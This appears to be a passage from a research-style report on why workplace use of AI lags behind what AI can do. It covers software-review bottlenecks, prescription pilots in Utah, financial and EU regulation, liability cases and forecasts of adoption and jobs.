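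Meanwhile, the number of pull requests across the company rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. As in the insurer's case, work should have piled up at review. Some did, and pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to merging. But the company avoided most of the queue by changing how it reviewed code.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
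|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. It is weaker evidence that the lighter reviews did no harm, because a team may tolerate a defect or not find it for years, and code that works today can be hard to maintain. A bottleneck therefore depends partly on how careful an organisation decides to be. The insurer, for example, could clear its queue immediately if the manager stopped reading the reports.

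Handing reviews to AI does not necessarily remove the difficulty of handling more code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, but only 13% to 23% let it produce review comments on its own. The results did not support the idea that AI review solves the problem, but they are correlations, and developers with the most code to review may be the most likely to turn to AI.

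The core software at the company studied by He and colleagues dates from 2012. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in code collections created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. This evidence about old systems is unusually direct because the employer, tools and target were the same in both cases. However, the newer code also uses more modern programming languages, so its age may not be the only reason for the larger gain.

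### From code to finished products

A merged pull request is still an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also measured the later stages, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers from a year earlier, and compared how each group's activity changed over the following 30 weeks. They did this for three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises, and agents that work alone. The table shows the three effects added together.

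| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain from AI shrinks at every stage, from a 180% rise in commits to a 30% rise in releases. The release figure leaves out agents that work alone, because they cannot publish a release themselves. A person still has to do that, which is part of the reason releases rise less than commits.

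Demirer and colleagues describe the shrinkage with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Zero would mean that AI's output is useless without a matching amount of human work, and values above one would mean that each can largely stand in for the other. Their estimate is 0.25. To see what this implies, let A be the factor by which AI multiplies the output of one stage, and let θ be the percentage gain at the next stage from a small 1% increase in what it receives. With human effort held fixed, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

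output of the next stage, relative to before = (θ × A⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code (A = 2) raises the next stage's output by 21%. An unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%, because the people at the next stage become the constraint. In practice, developers can move to wherever work is waiting, so the formula probably overstates how strict the limit is.

The gain shrank again when the software reached the public. The number of new applications rose in three of four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store, and changed little in the fourth. But total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share did not reach even a modest audience. The researchers could not tell whether the extra applications were not very good or people need time to discover them. Their data do not cover software that companies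 build for their own use.

The two software studies are compatible, although one reports a doubling and the other a 30% gain. Pull requests rose strongly in both, but only the GitHub study also measured releases, where people still do more of the work.

### Does experience with AI spread?

Bottlenecks would ease if learning to use AI for one task made it easier to use for the next. In Bick and colleagues' model, experience may lower the part of the adoption cost that applies to all of a worker's tasks. But people who like AI will also use it for more tasks, whether or not they have learned anything. The researchers tried to separate learning from enthusiasm in three ways.

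Among 6,565 workers who used AI for at least one task, those who had already been using it six months earlier applied it to 0.43 more tasks than newer users did, or about 9% of the 4.7 tasks that the average worker performs. The comparison accounts for occupation, age, sex and the number of tasks, but it assumes that early and late adopters are otherwise equally inclined to use AI. That assumption is doubtful because people often adopt AI early out of enthusiasm for it.

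To get around this problem, the researchers used differences in the tasks that jobs include. Suppose two office managers both write reports, but one also analyses data, which many people use AI for, and the other orders supplies, which few people use AI for. If using AI for one task makes people more likely to use it for others, the first manager should be more likely to use it for reports. The researchers predicted each worker's AI use from what other people did on the same tasks, so that the worker's own enthusiasm didn't affect the prediction. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of a worker's other tasks done with AI was associated with a rise of 5.4 to 7.0 points in the chance of using it for a given task.

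This approach assumes that enthusiasts do not end up with different tasks from others in their broad occupational group, such as management. Bick and colleagues could not compare people within narrow occupations, because the people in each one had tasks that were too similar. AI use could also spread between tasks through access rather than learning, because an employer that buys AI for data analysis may make it available for reports as well.

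Their evidence from outside work partly answers that objection. Using the same kind of prediction, they estimated that adopting AI at work makes a person about 50 percentage points more likely to use it at home, where an employer's subscription is a less obvious explanation. But the estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error of about 25 points either way, and it again assumes that enthusiasts do not sort themselves into particular tasks.

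The software studies disagree about whether users also get more out of AI with practice. In one study, He and colleagues found that a developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and was higher the more they had used it. But developers who produce more code also accumulate more AI use. The study found no clear extra gain for AI users after new models appeared, but by the last model release only 36 people were working without AI, too few for a good comparison.

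Demirer and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by following people who adopted Claude Code soon after its launch. These users' output jumped when Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5. Early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model stayed the same, showed no such growth. This suggests that the gains came from better models rather than practice. However, accepting a suggested line of code takes much less skill than directing an agent, so autocomplete users may have had little to learn. Even if practice adds little to output, people could still learn to use AI for more tasks, and Bick and colleagues tested this.

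### A delay before the gains, or no gains?

Reorganisation can make a firm look less productive at first. Suppose 10 people process 100 orders a week. For a year, two of them stop processing orders and instead clean up the data, connect the AI and rewrite the procedures. Output falls to 80 orders a week, or eight per person. Once they finish, the same 10 people process 130. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because output per person goes from 10 to 8 to 13, which looks roughly like a J on a graph. The dip is partly a measurement problem, because the two people were building something valuable that nobody counted as output.

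Earlier information technology offers a precedent. Large investments in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only when organisations also reorganised workflows, acquired new skills and decentralised decision-making, as He and colleagues point out.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, similarly model AI as carrying out unbroken chains of steps, and find that returns do not rise steadily as AI improves but can resemble a J-curve. They also found that AI was more likely to carry out a step if it carried out the neighbouring ones, as one would expect if handovers take extra time or effort. A firm may therefore have to rearrange a process before it gains much.

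A simpler explanation for disappointing results is that the tools add little. A firm with nothing to show after a year can always use the J-curve as an excuse and say that the upturn is still to come. The J-curve is useful only if it makes predictions that the simpler explanation does not, namely that firms will spend time or money on reorganisation while their results are poor, and that those that spend more will later get better results than those that spend less.

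The software evidence fully supports neither explanation. Developers at the company produced about 1.5 times as much after adopting the tools, which counts against the view that the tools added nothing. But their output did not follow a J-curve either, because it barely changed when the target was announced and then rose without first falling. The increase was expensive, with monthly spending on Claude Code rising from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Because the company had a generous budget, this spending is poor evidence of the code's value.

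More code and more applications have not led people to use new applications more. Bottlenecks could explain this, but so could a lack of demand for what the extra code does. Neither software study measured how much firms invested in reorganisation, so neither can show whether that investment pays off later.

A more practical test would be to modernise the company's older software and see whether the gain from AI there rises from 12% towards the 44% in newer code. If it did, the old system would have been the obstacle. If the gain stayed at 12%, the more likely explanation would be that AI helps less with that kind of work.

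## How do liability and regulation limit what can be delegated?

An organisation may keep a task with people for legal reasons, even when its AI does the task well and has access to every system it needs. These legal obstacles fall into four kinds.

| Legal obstacle | What it does | Example | Would more accurate AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved acts | Only a licensed person may do the task | Prescribing medicine | No, because the law would have to change |
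| Duties to document, explain or supervise | AI may do the task, but people have to do extra work around it | Deciding on loans | Mostly not, because the extra work stays the same |
| Liability | The organisation pays for harm that its AI causes | Answering customers' questions | Partly, because fewer errors mean fewer claims |
| Confidentiality | Certain information may not go into the AI tool | Summarising patients' records | No, because what matters is who receives the data |

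Forecasting AI use from AI's abilities is therefore more reasonable for tasks held back by liability than for the others. Some tasks, including the drug-refill task in Utah, face all four obstacles at once.

### Prescriptions without a doctor

Utah's AI office can sign agreements that temporarily exempt a company from particular state rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) offers only narrow relief. The state's licensing division refrains from action against Doctronic, but all other state and federal laws still apply, including those on privacy and cybersecurity. The agreement lasts 12 months, and either the office or the company may end it at any time for any reason.

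The federal position is less clear. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees AI that directly affects medical care, but Doctronic regards its service as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell Perrone whether they had asked for the FDA's permission. A state waiver may therefore not be enough for a company that wants to operate nationally.

On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health announced that Utah had approved a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot covers only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne, and that a doctor sees other cases. Patients answer questions and scan their faces from five angles. A first prescription generally takes more judgement than a renewal, because no doctor has already chosen the drug.

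In both pilots, doctors check less as cases accumulate. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the thresholds for Doctronic, which handles renewals of nearly 200 medications. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives those for Nolla.

| Doctors' role | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (first acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Approve before the prescription goes out | First 250 requests in each group of medicines | First 100 patients, with two doctors for each |
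| Review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
| Review a sample afterwards | All later requests | 10% a month, plus any case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor |

The description of the final stage of Doctronic's pilot comes from the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter in which officials refused the medical board's request to suspend the pilot. Fierce Healthcare had reported that sampling would begin one stage earlier, but the letter is the more reliable source on the state's own agreement.

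Nolla's doctors carry out 200 reviews for every 100 prescriptions in the first stage, 100 in the second and at least 10 in the third. The pilot is therefore unlikely to save much medical labour until the third stage. To reach that stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with its doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

With so few patients, these targets cannot rule out much. If none of 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With 500 patients, it could be as high as about 0.6%. An AI whose true agreement rate was 90% would have a 6% chance of matching the doctors in at least 95 of 100 cases. This may be enough evidence for acne, which Nolla chose partly because treating it carries little risk, but it would be weak evidence for heart drugs.

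The result also depends on what counts as agreement. In Doctronic's early results, the first doctor to review each recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. When that doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved in 97% of cases, Fierce Healthcare reports. Doctronic cites the 97% figure in public. Only that figure would meet a 95% target like Nolla's.

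The waiver has not yet moved much work to AI. Doctronic received 2,317 refill requests between January and September 2026, and its AI completed fewer than 600 of them, about a quarter, according to company data that Nonalgorithmic cites from the radio station KUER. The AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, but that figure may leave out people who gave up, had no valid prescription or asked for a drug that was not on the list. If so, these obstacles remained after the state waived the legal restriction.

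### How far do financial rules reduce exposure?

Financial firms can use AI for many tasks as long as people do additional work around it. Staff may have to review the output, document how the firm reached a decision, control who sees clients' information and put their names to the result. Backman and Makridis (2026), in *Capable but Not Deployable*, estimated how much such requirements lower exposure scores:

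1. They took 2,199 O\*NET tasks from 99 occupations in finance and insurance.
2. Eight leading AI models scored each task for whether AI was capable of doing it.
3. The models scored the tasks again with information about the finance industry, and then with the names of the regulations that apply.
4. The researchers compared each model's scores with its own earlier ones, so a model that gives high scores to everything did not distort the result.

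They call the fall in the scores the institutional markdown:

markdown = (capability score − score with rules) / capability score

All eight models in the study gave tasks lower scores when the rules were factored in than for capability alone. The average reduction was about one-fifth, equivalent to a score falling from 0.60 to 0.48. The reduction was largest for regulated jobs in which staff deal with clients, such as giving credit or financial advice, and smallest for marketing, software and support.

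The models' average markdown of one-fifth could mean that rules block one task in five, or that they make every task slightly harder to hand over. In either case, most of what AI could do in finance would remain open to it, so these rules explain only a small part of the gap between exposure and use.

Financial firms' use of AI is broadly consistent with this. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), more than 80% of firms in the industry have adopted AI to some extent, and 52% are experimenting with agents. Software engineering is the most mature use, which fits the small markdown for software. However, programmers were also early users of AI in industries with few such rules, so this is weak support for the study's ranking of jobs.

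### Can an AI model judge what a bank may deploy?

A model that has just read a list of regulations may lower its score because the question seems to call for it, so the fact that all eight models did so is weaker evidence than it appears. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, extra material also lowered the scores, without improving the ranking of tasks. Backman and Makridis could test for this by giving the models equally long passages about finance that are unrelated to regulation.

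The models' answers also differed more as the models received more information about finance. Some of this disagreement may reflect real differences between firms, since one bank may approve a tool that another rejects. But the models may also have been guessing. Their training data probably included the public rules, whereas a bank's internal policies and its conversations with regulators are mostly private.

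The models also can't easily separate legal obstacles from other ones. Brookings' *Hybrid jobs* notes that clients may resist decisions made by AI alone, particularly about managing their wealth. A model that predicts such resistance might give a financial adviser's tasks a low score even if no rule prevents AI from doing them.

People inside financial institutions mention regulation as an obstacle to using AI. *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (2026) draws on six interviews and 14 survey responses from staff at banks and consultancies about using AI to track cyberattacks. The obstacles included "regulatory defensibility" (roughly, whether a bank could justify its use of AI to a regulator), poorly connected data and dependence on suppliers. The sample is enough to show that the problem exists but too small to show how common it is.

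A better test of the models would be whether their scores predict which AI projects banks' compliance departments approved or rejected. Researchers would need several banks to list those decisions.

### The evidence from share prices

Backman and Makridis also calculated markdowns for listed financial firms, based on the mix of staff each firm employed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They then followed each firm's shares for three years and measured the abnormal return, which is the share's return minus the market's.

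The half of firms with larger markdowns did about 25 percentage points worse than the other half. The researchers found no gap when they sorted the firms by technical exposure alone. One interpretation is that investors expected AI to benefit firms only if regulation let them use it.

But firms with large markdowns employ many people in lending and advice, so they probably differ from other firms in what they sell as well as in how they can use AI. The three years also included high interest rates and the failure of several US banks in March 2023, which could have hurt lenders regardless of ChatGPT. The researchers found no gap as large in any earlier three-year period, which makes chance a less likely cause but does not rule out other events. They compared only a few types of financial firm around one event, and they do not claim that the markdown caused the poor returns.

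### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on organisations that use AI for purposes it classes as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants, marking exams or deciding who gets credit. Such an organisation will have to:

- follow the developer's instructions;
- give the job of oversight to trained people with the authority to act;
- check that any data it supplies suit the purpose;
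- monitor the system, report serious incidents and stop using it if necessary;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months;
- tell its workers, and the people its decisions affect, that it is using the system.

Public bodies that plan to use AI, and firms that plan to use it to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, will also have to assess its effects on people's rights before they start.

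None of these duties requires a person to approve every decision. An employer could let AI rank 1,000 applicants if a trained recruiter could understand, override or stop the system. The Act also exempts some narrow or preparatory work, such as converting CVs to a standard layout. Employers therefore have a reason to use AI for preparation and make the decisions themselves, even where AI could do both.

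The EU planned to apply the high-risk duties from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for AI used for the purposes listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers (National Law Review, July 2026).

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses cannot directly explain low AI use in European surveys, because they have been delayed until December 2027. Some firms may have held back because they expected the duties, but the surveys do not measure this. If the duties are a serious obstacle, growth in AI use for ranking job applicants should slow after that date compared with growth in similar office work that the Act does not class as high-risk.

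### Who pays when AI is wrong?

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a Canadian tribunal decided in February 2024, is the best-known early case on this question. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. This contradicted the airline's policy, and the airline refused to pay. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

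The damages were small, but AI can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. If 10,000 customers relied on the same false promise and each won the same amount, the airline would owe C$6.5 million. One employee who misunderstood the policy would be unlikely to mislead so many people.

Later US cases concern the companies that supply AI. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed Derek Mobley, a job applicant, to pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers. The judge accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent if they had delegated part of their hiring to it. The judge did not find that Workday had discriminated, and the decision did not free employers from liability.

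In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a case over false statements ChatGPT generated about a radio host. The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong. Warnings may be less useful to a business whose own chatbot answers questions about its products, because the business is inviting customers to rely on the answers.

Companies can also try to limit their liability in the terms that users accept. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* pointed out that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for its system. Doctronic's agreement with the state preserved patients' right to seek legal remedies, but its clauses on safeguards did not prohibit such disclaimers. The state's later agreement with Nolla, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*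 (2026), bars the company from using its terms to exclude or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output.

Insurance could make such a risk manageable, but insurers are divided over whether to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for many US insurers, introduced wording they can use to exclude generative AI harms from general liability cover. But in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays for certain losses if an AI tool performs worse than expected. Appalach AI's *Utah Lets AI Renew Prescriptions* says that Doctronic has malpractice insurance matching the liability standards for physicians, but does not give the price or limits of the cover.

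Such insurance is hard to price because the harm may be rare but expensive. If a wrong renewal led to a $1 million claim, the $4 fee Doctronic charges patients would cover such claims on its own only if they followed fewer than 1 in 250,000 renewals. The company has reported no adverse events, but even if 600 renewals had caused no harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 1 in 200. Doctors also approved each renewal in the first phase, so these cases are poor evidence of what would happen without that approval.

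### Keeping data out of AI tools

Confidentiality rules can stop someone from using AI even for a first draft. US health privacy law generally requires a hospital to have a suitable contract with any company that handles patients' records for it, so a medical secretary who pastes a patient's notes into a free chatbot may break the law, however good the summary is. This could be one reason so few medical secretaries use AI.

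Nolla's agreement shows how such rules can allow AI while restricting what happens to the data. The company may not sell or transfer patients' information to third parties, with a few exceptions, including one for providers of hosting and technical services that act strictly on Nolla's behalf. That exception could cover a company that runs an AI model for Nolla, but probably not one that keeps the face scans to train its own products.

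Many organisations can therefore protect confidentiality through contracts and software. A bank can pay for a model whose supplier promises not to keep the bank's data, or run an open model on its own computers. Both options cost money and require expertise, so confidentiality is probably a greater obstacle for a small accountancy firm than for a large bank.

### Do rules slow delegation down or speed it up?

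Doctronic's need for a waiver is evidence that rules can delay delegation. The company's co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that not taking prescribed medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and he attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. That would be 37,500 deaths a year. But his examples of this difficulty included being unable to afford the medicine, which renewing a prescription with AI does not solve.

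The pilot's benefits are still uncertain. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had no robust evidence of them, because it had planned to measure most outcomes in later phases. Faster renewals could also lead to missed diagnoses, because doctors use the expiry of a prescription to bring patients in and check for other health problems.

Others argue that clear rules encourage delegation because organisations know what they must do and insurers know what they are covering. An insurer needs to know who would be liable, what standard a court would apply and how often the AI fails. Nolla's agreement helps clarify who would be liable by banning disclaimers, and the doctors' reviews will provide some evidence of how often the AI fails. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* says Utah's AI law also clarified businesses'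 liability and legal defences.

Zach Boyd, the director of Utah's AI office, says that companies apply for relief either because the law is ambiguous or because it forbids their product. Clarifying the rules could resolve an ambiguity without loosening them, but it would not allow a company to sell a forbidden product.

More companies have followed Doctronic. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Legion, August AI and Nolla, and reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. This growth is consistent with the idea that a known route to approval attracts companies, but Utah made its rules clearer and looser at the same time, so its pilots cannot show which change mattered more.

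Other states may provide a better comparison. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, while lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licences for AI medical services, according to Perrone. A licence could be harder to obtain than a waiver but would probably last longer. If companies and insurers prefer states with demanding licences to those with easy but temporary waivers, they probably value clear rules more than lenient ones.

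## How fast is the gap closing, and has it shown up in jobs?

More people use AI each year, but AI can also do more each year, so the gap between exposure and use can grow even while use is rising. Suppose AI could do 40% of a country's work in one year and 60% two years later, while the share of work people do with AI rose from 10% to 20%. The gap would grow from 30 to 40 percentage points.

- Gap: from 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points to 60 − 20 = 40 percentage points
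- Share of feasible work done with AI: from 10/40 = 25% to 20/60 = 33%

The gap has widened by 10 points, even though people are using a larger part of what AI can do.

Observed exposure avoids this difficulty by holding feasibility fixed at the 2023 scores, which Anthropic describes as tied to what LLMs could do in early 2023. Tasks that became feasible later do not count towards the gap, however slow organisations are to use AI for them. A gap measured this way will seem to close faster than one measured against current AI.

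### More users, but little more time per user

AI use can grow because more people use it or because each person uses it for more. The Real-Time Population Survey measures both. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports the survey's results for US workers. The three series cover roughly the same period.

| Measure | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
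| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours in which people used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of all work hours it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Dividing the hours by the number of users gives a rough measure of depth. For someone with a 40-hour week:

- Time with AI: from 0.041/0.282 × 40 = 5.8 hours to 0.063/0.392 × 40 = 6.4 hours
- Time saved: about 2¼ hours in both periods

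About three-quarters of the growth in hours therefore came from new users. The FRED Blog concludes that existing users are relying on AI more heavily, but these figures only weakly support that. Weekly hours per workplace user were flat between November 2024 and May 2026, so most of the small rise may have come earlier.

The survey could also miss changes in how much each person uses AI. According to FRED, the St. Louis Fed's economic database, people report their active use in broad bands, such as one to four hours a day. Someone who goes from 90 minutes to three hours stays in the same band. Someone who gives an agent a two-hour job, then turns to other work, may report only a few minutes. Flat hours are therefore good evidence that people are not spending much more of their day with chatbots, but weak evidence about how much work they delegate to agents.

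Other surveys also find that many people who use AI use it infrequently. In an autumn 2025 Gallup poll reported by Fortune (2026), nearly half of US workers used AI at least a few times a year, up from 21% in 2023, but only 12% used it daily. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 30% of people who use AI at work had not used it in the previous week.

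Businesses show a similar pattern. In the Census Bureau's extra questions of November 2025 to February 2026, 64% of firms using AI had changed nothing about the business in order to use it, as Tabarrok reports. Among firms where AI had taken over some of an employee's tasks, the share that described the number as large rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years. That is fast growth from a very small base. About 18% of firms used AI, and AI had taken over employees' tasks at about a tenth of those:

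0.18 × 0.10 × 0.071 ≈ 0.0013, or about one firm in 800

### When will half of US firms use AI?

A simple way to forecast adoption is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shape that rises slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again near its ceiling. If the ceiling is 100%, the odds of adoption (users divided by non-users) grow by the same factor every year.

In the BTOS, adoption rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, which is 46 weeks later.

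1. Starting odds: 0.173/0.827 = 0.209
2. Latest odds: 0.246/0.754 = 0.326
3. Growth: 0.326/0.209 = 1.56 in 46 weeks, or about 1.65 a year
4. Time until the odds reach 1, which means half of firms: ln(1/0.326)/ln(1.65) ≈ 2.2 years

Half of US firms would therefore use AI by around the end of 2028. But curves with other shapes fit the same two points equally well.

| Assumption about growth | Half of firms use AI by |
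|---|---|
| Logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% | End of 2028 |
| Straight line | Late 2029 |
| Logistic curve with a ceiling of 60% | End of 2029 |
| Logistic curve with a ceiling of 50% | Never |

A ceiling of 60% is plausible. In early 2026, 38% of businesses in Britain said AI was not relevant to them, although that share had been falling quickly. Small errors in the data also change the projected date. The first curve would reach 50% in September 2028 if the true starting figure were 16.3%, and in May 2029 if it were 18.3%.

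A more serious limit is that the forecast covers only how many firms use AI, not how much work they delegate to it. Forecasting delegation would require repeated measurements of it, and the closest BTOS question, about how many tasks AI has taken over, has been asked only twice so far.

### How electricity and computers spread

Electricity is the usual example of a technology that took decades to change work. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories around 1900 and about half by 1920, according to the economic historian Paul David. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the factory around the flow of work.

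Personal computers spread faster. IBM launched its PC in 1981, and about a quarter of US workers used some kind of computer at work by 1984 and nearly half by 1993. Generative AI has spread faster still, with 28% of workers using it weekly less than two years after ChatGPT's release.

AI use could start quickly because people can open a chatbot on a computer they already own, whereas a factory had to buy motors and wiring before it could use electricity. Reorganising work around AI may still be slow. The 64% of firms that have changed nothing for AI resemble factory owners who replaced only the steam engine. If AI follows the same course as electricity, most of the gains are still to come, but the comparison cannot show whether it will, or how long the gains will take.

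### Will AI remove its own obstacles?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They do not treat such obstacles as permanent and want researchers to ask whether drug testing could safely be made faster. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

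They contrast their position with the belief, which they attribute to many heads of AI companies, that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will remove such obstacles. They are describing a view they oppose, and a more modest version of it is easier to defend. AI does not need to be all-powerful to write software that connects two old systems, check another model's work or prepare the documents a regulator wants. The company that doubled its developers' output similarly had AI tools review most of its code changes.

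The disagreement is largely about whether the remaining obstacles are mostly technical work or mostly decisions for people with legal authority or something to lose. Better AI can help with the technical work but may help much less with the decisions. With a more capable model, Doctronic would still have needed permission to renew prescriptions in Utah, though officials might have agreed sooner.

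Recent experience gives more support to Kapoor and colleagues, at least for the average worker. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold in less than a year, while the time each user spent with AI hardly changed. However, the average could hide a fast start at a few firms, which is where those who expect rapid change would look first. The top 1% of Ramp's customers, for example, already spend thousands of dollars per employee on AI.

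### Capability and use in Anthropic's scenarios

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, built a model for Anthropic that keeps these two questions apart. Its main inputs are:

- the share of tasks that AI affects;
- diffusion, or how widely people use AI for those tasks;
- the productivity gain on each task;
- the share of AI use that automates work instead of augmenting it;
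- the number of new tasks for people that appear for each task AI automates.

The model treats each performance of a task separately, so a law firm might review some contracts with AI and others without it. If AI affects 50% of tasks and people use it for 20% of that work, they use it for 10% of all work. The result is also 10% if AI affects only 20% of tasks but people use it for 50% of that work. An exposure score measures only the share of tasks that AI affects.

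The model also assumes that tasks depend on one another, much as in O-ring automation. Making one task cheaper therefore raises output less than it would if firms could easily substitute that task for others.

Korinek and colleagues describe three possible futures. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) describes how widely AI is used in the modest one, and the business technology site i-SCOOP describes the substantial one. "Cognitive" jobs are those in management, the professions, sales and offices.

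| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in 2030 | Used for 4% of all tasks | Able to do half of knowledge work, but people still do most of it | Does almost half of today's cognitive work |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| Jobs in 2030 | Unemployment 0.1 points higher | 4% fewer cognitive jobs | Nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed |

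In the substantial scenario, AI can do about as much cognitive work as it actually does in the extreme scenario. Slow adoption is therefore an important part of the difference between the two, though they may differ in other inputs too.

The researchers attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 US adults, whose median answers were close to the substantial scenario, but this is evidence only of what people expect. Someone who thinks AI will remove its own obstacles could object that the model leaves out robotics and some ways AI could speed up its own development.

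The scenarios differ little until after 2027, so small effects on jobs so far would be expected whether AI's effects will stay modest or a much larger change has only begun. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two should show how fast AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing.

### Unemployment among exposed workers

Anthropic compared unemployment among the quarter of US workers with the highest observed exposure and the 30% with none. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment has risen very slightly in the exposed group relative to the unexposed group, but the difference is too small to distinguish from zero.

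The comparison could detect a change in unemployment of roughly one percentage point or more. US unemployment doubled in the recession of 2007 to 2009. The comparison would have shown a similar doubling among exposed workers alone, from 3% to 6%, but it could easily have missed a rise from 3% to 3.5%.

The comparison cancels out anything that affects both groups equally, so it would not show a rise in unemployment that AI caused equally in both. It cannot separate the effects of AI from those of other shocks that hit office workers hardest. The choice of usage data can also change the results of such comparisons, as Yin and Ogut found for employment.

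### Fewer young people starting exposed jobs

Unemployment figures can miss people who never get a first job, because many have no previous occupation on record and some stop looking. So Anthropic also measured the share of people aged 22 to 25 who started a new job each month. In occupations with no observed exposure, the rate stayed at about 2%. In the most exposed occupations, it began to fall behind in 2024, and over the whole period since ChatGPT's release it averaged 14% below its 2022 level. There was no such fall for workers over 25.

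The 14% fall is only just statistically significant, and researchers who examine several outcomes will sometimes find one that looks significant by chance. But payroll records make chance a less likely explanation. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in these records that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 6% to 16%, mostly because employers hired fewer of them.

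That still doesn't show that AI was the cause. Some young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to university. Employers that hired too many people during the pandemic would also cut back on new recruits first.

Computer science graduates may be the clearest case. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports data comparing their prospects with those of people who graduated into a major recession. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) puts unemployment among all new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026 and says AI may be partly responsible.

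### What employers report

The Census Bureau directly asked firms that use AI whether AI had changed their number of employees in the previous six months.

| Effect of AI on total employment | December 2023 to February 2024 | November 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

The results were similar for small and large firms. In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, about nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment so far. That survey found far higher adoption than the BTOS, so reported job effects are rare whichever estimate of adoption is right.

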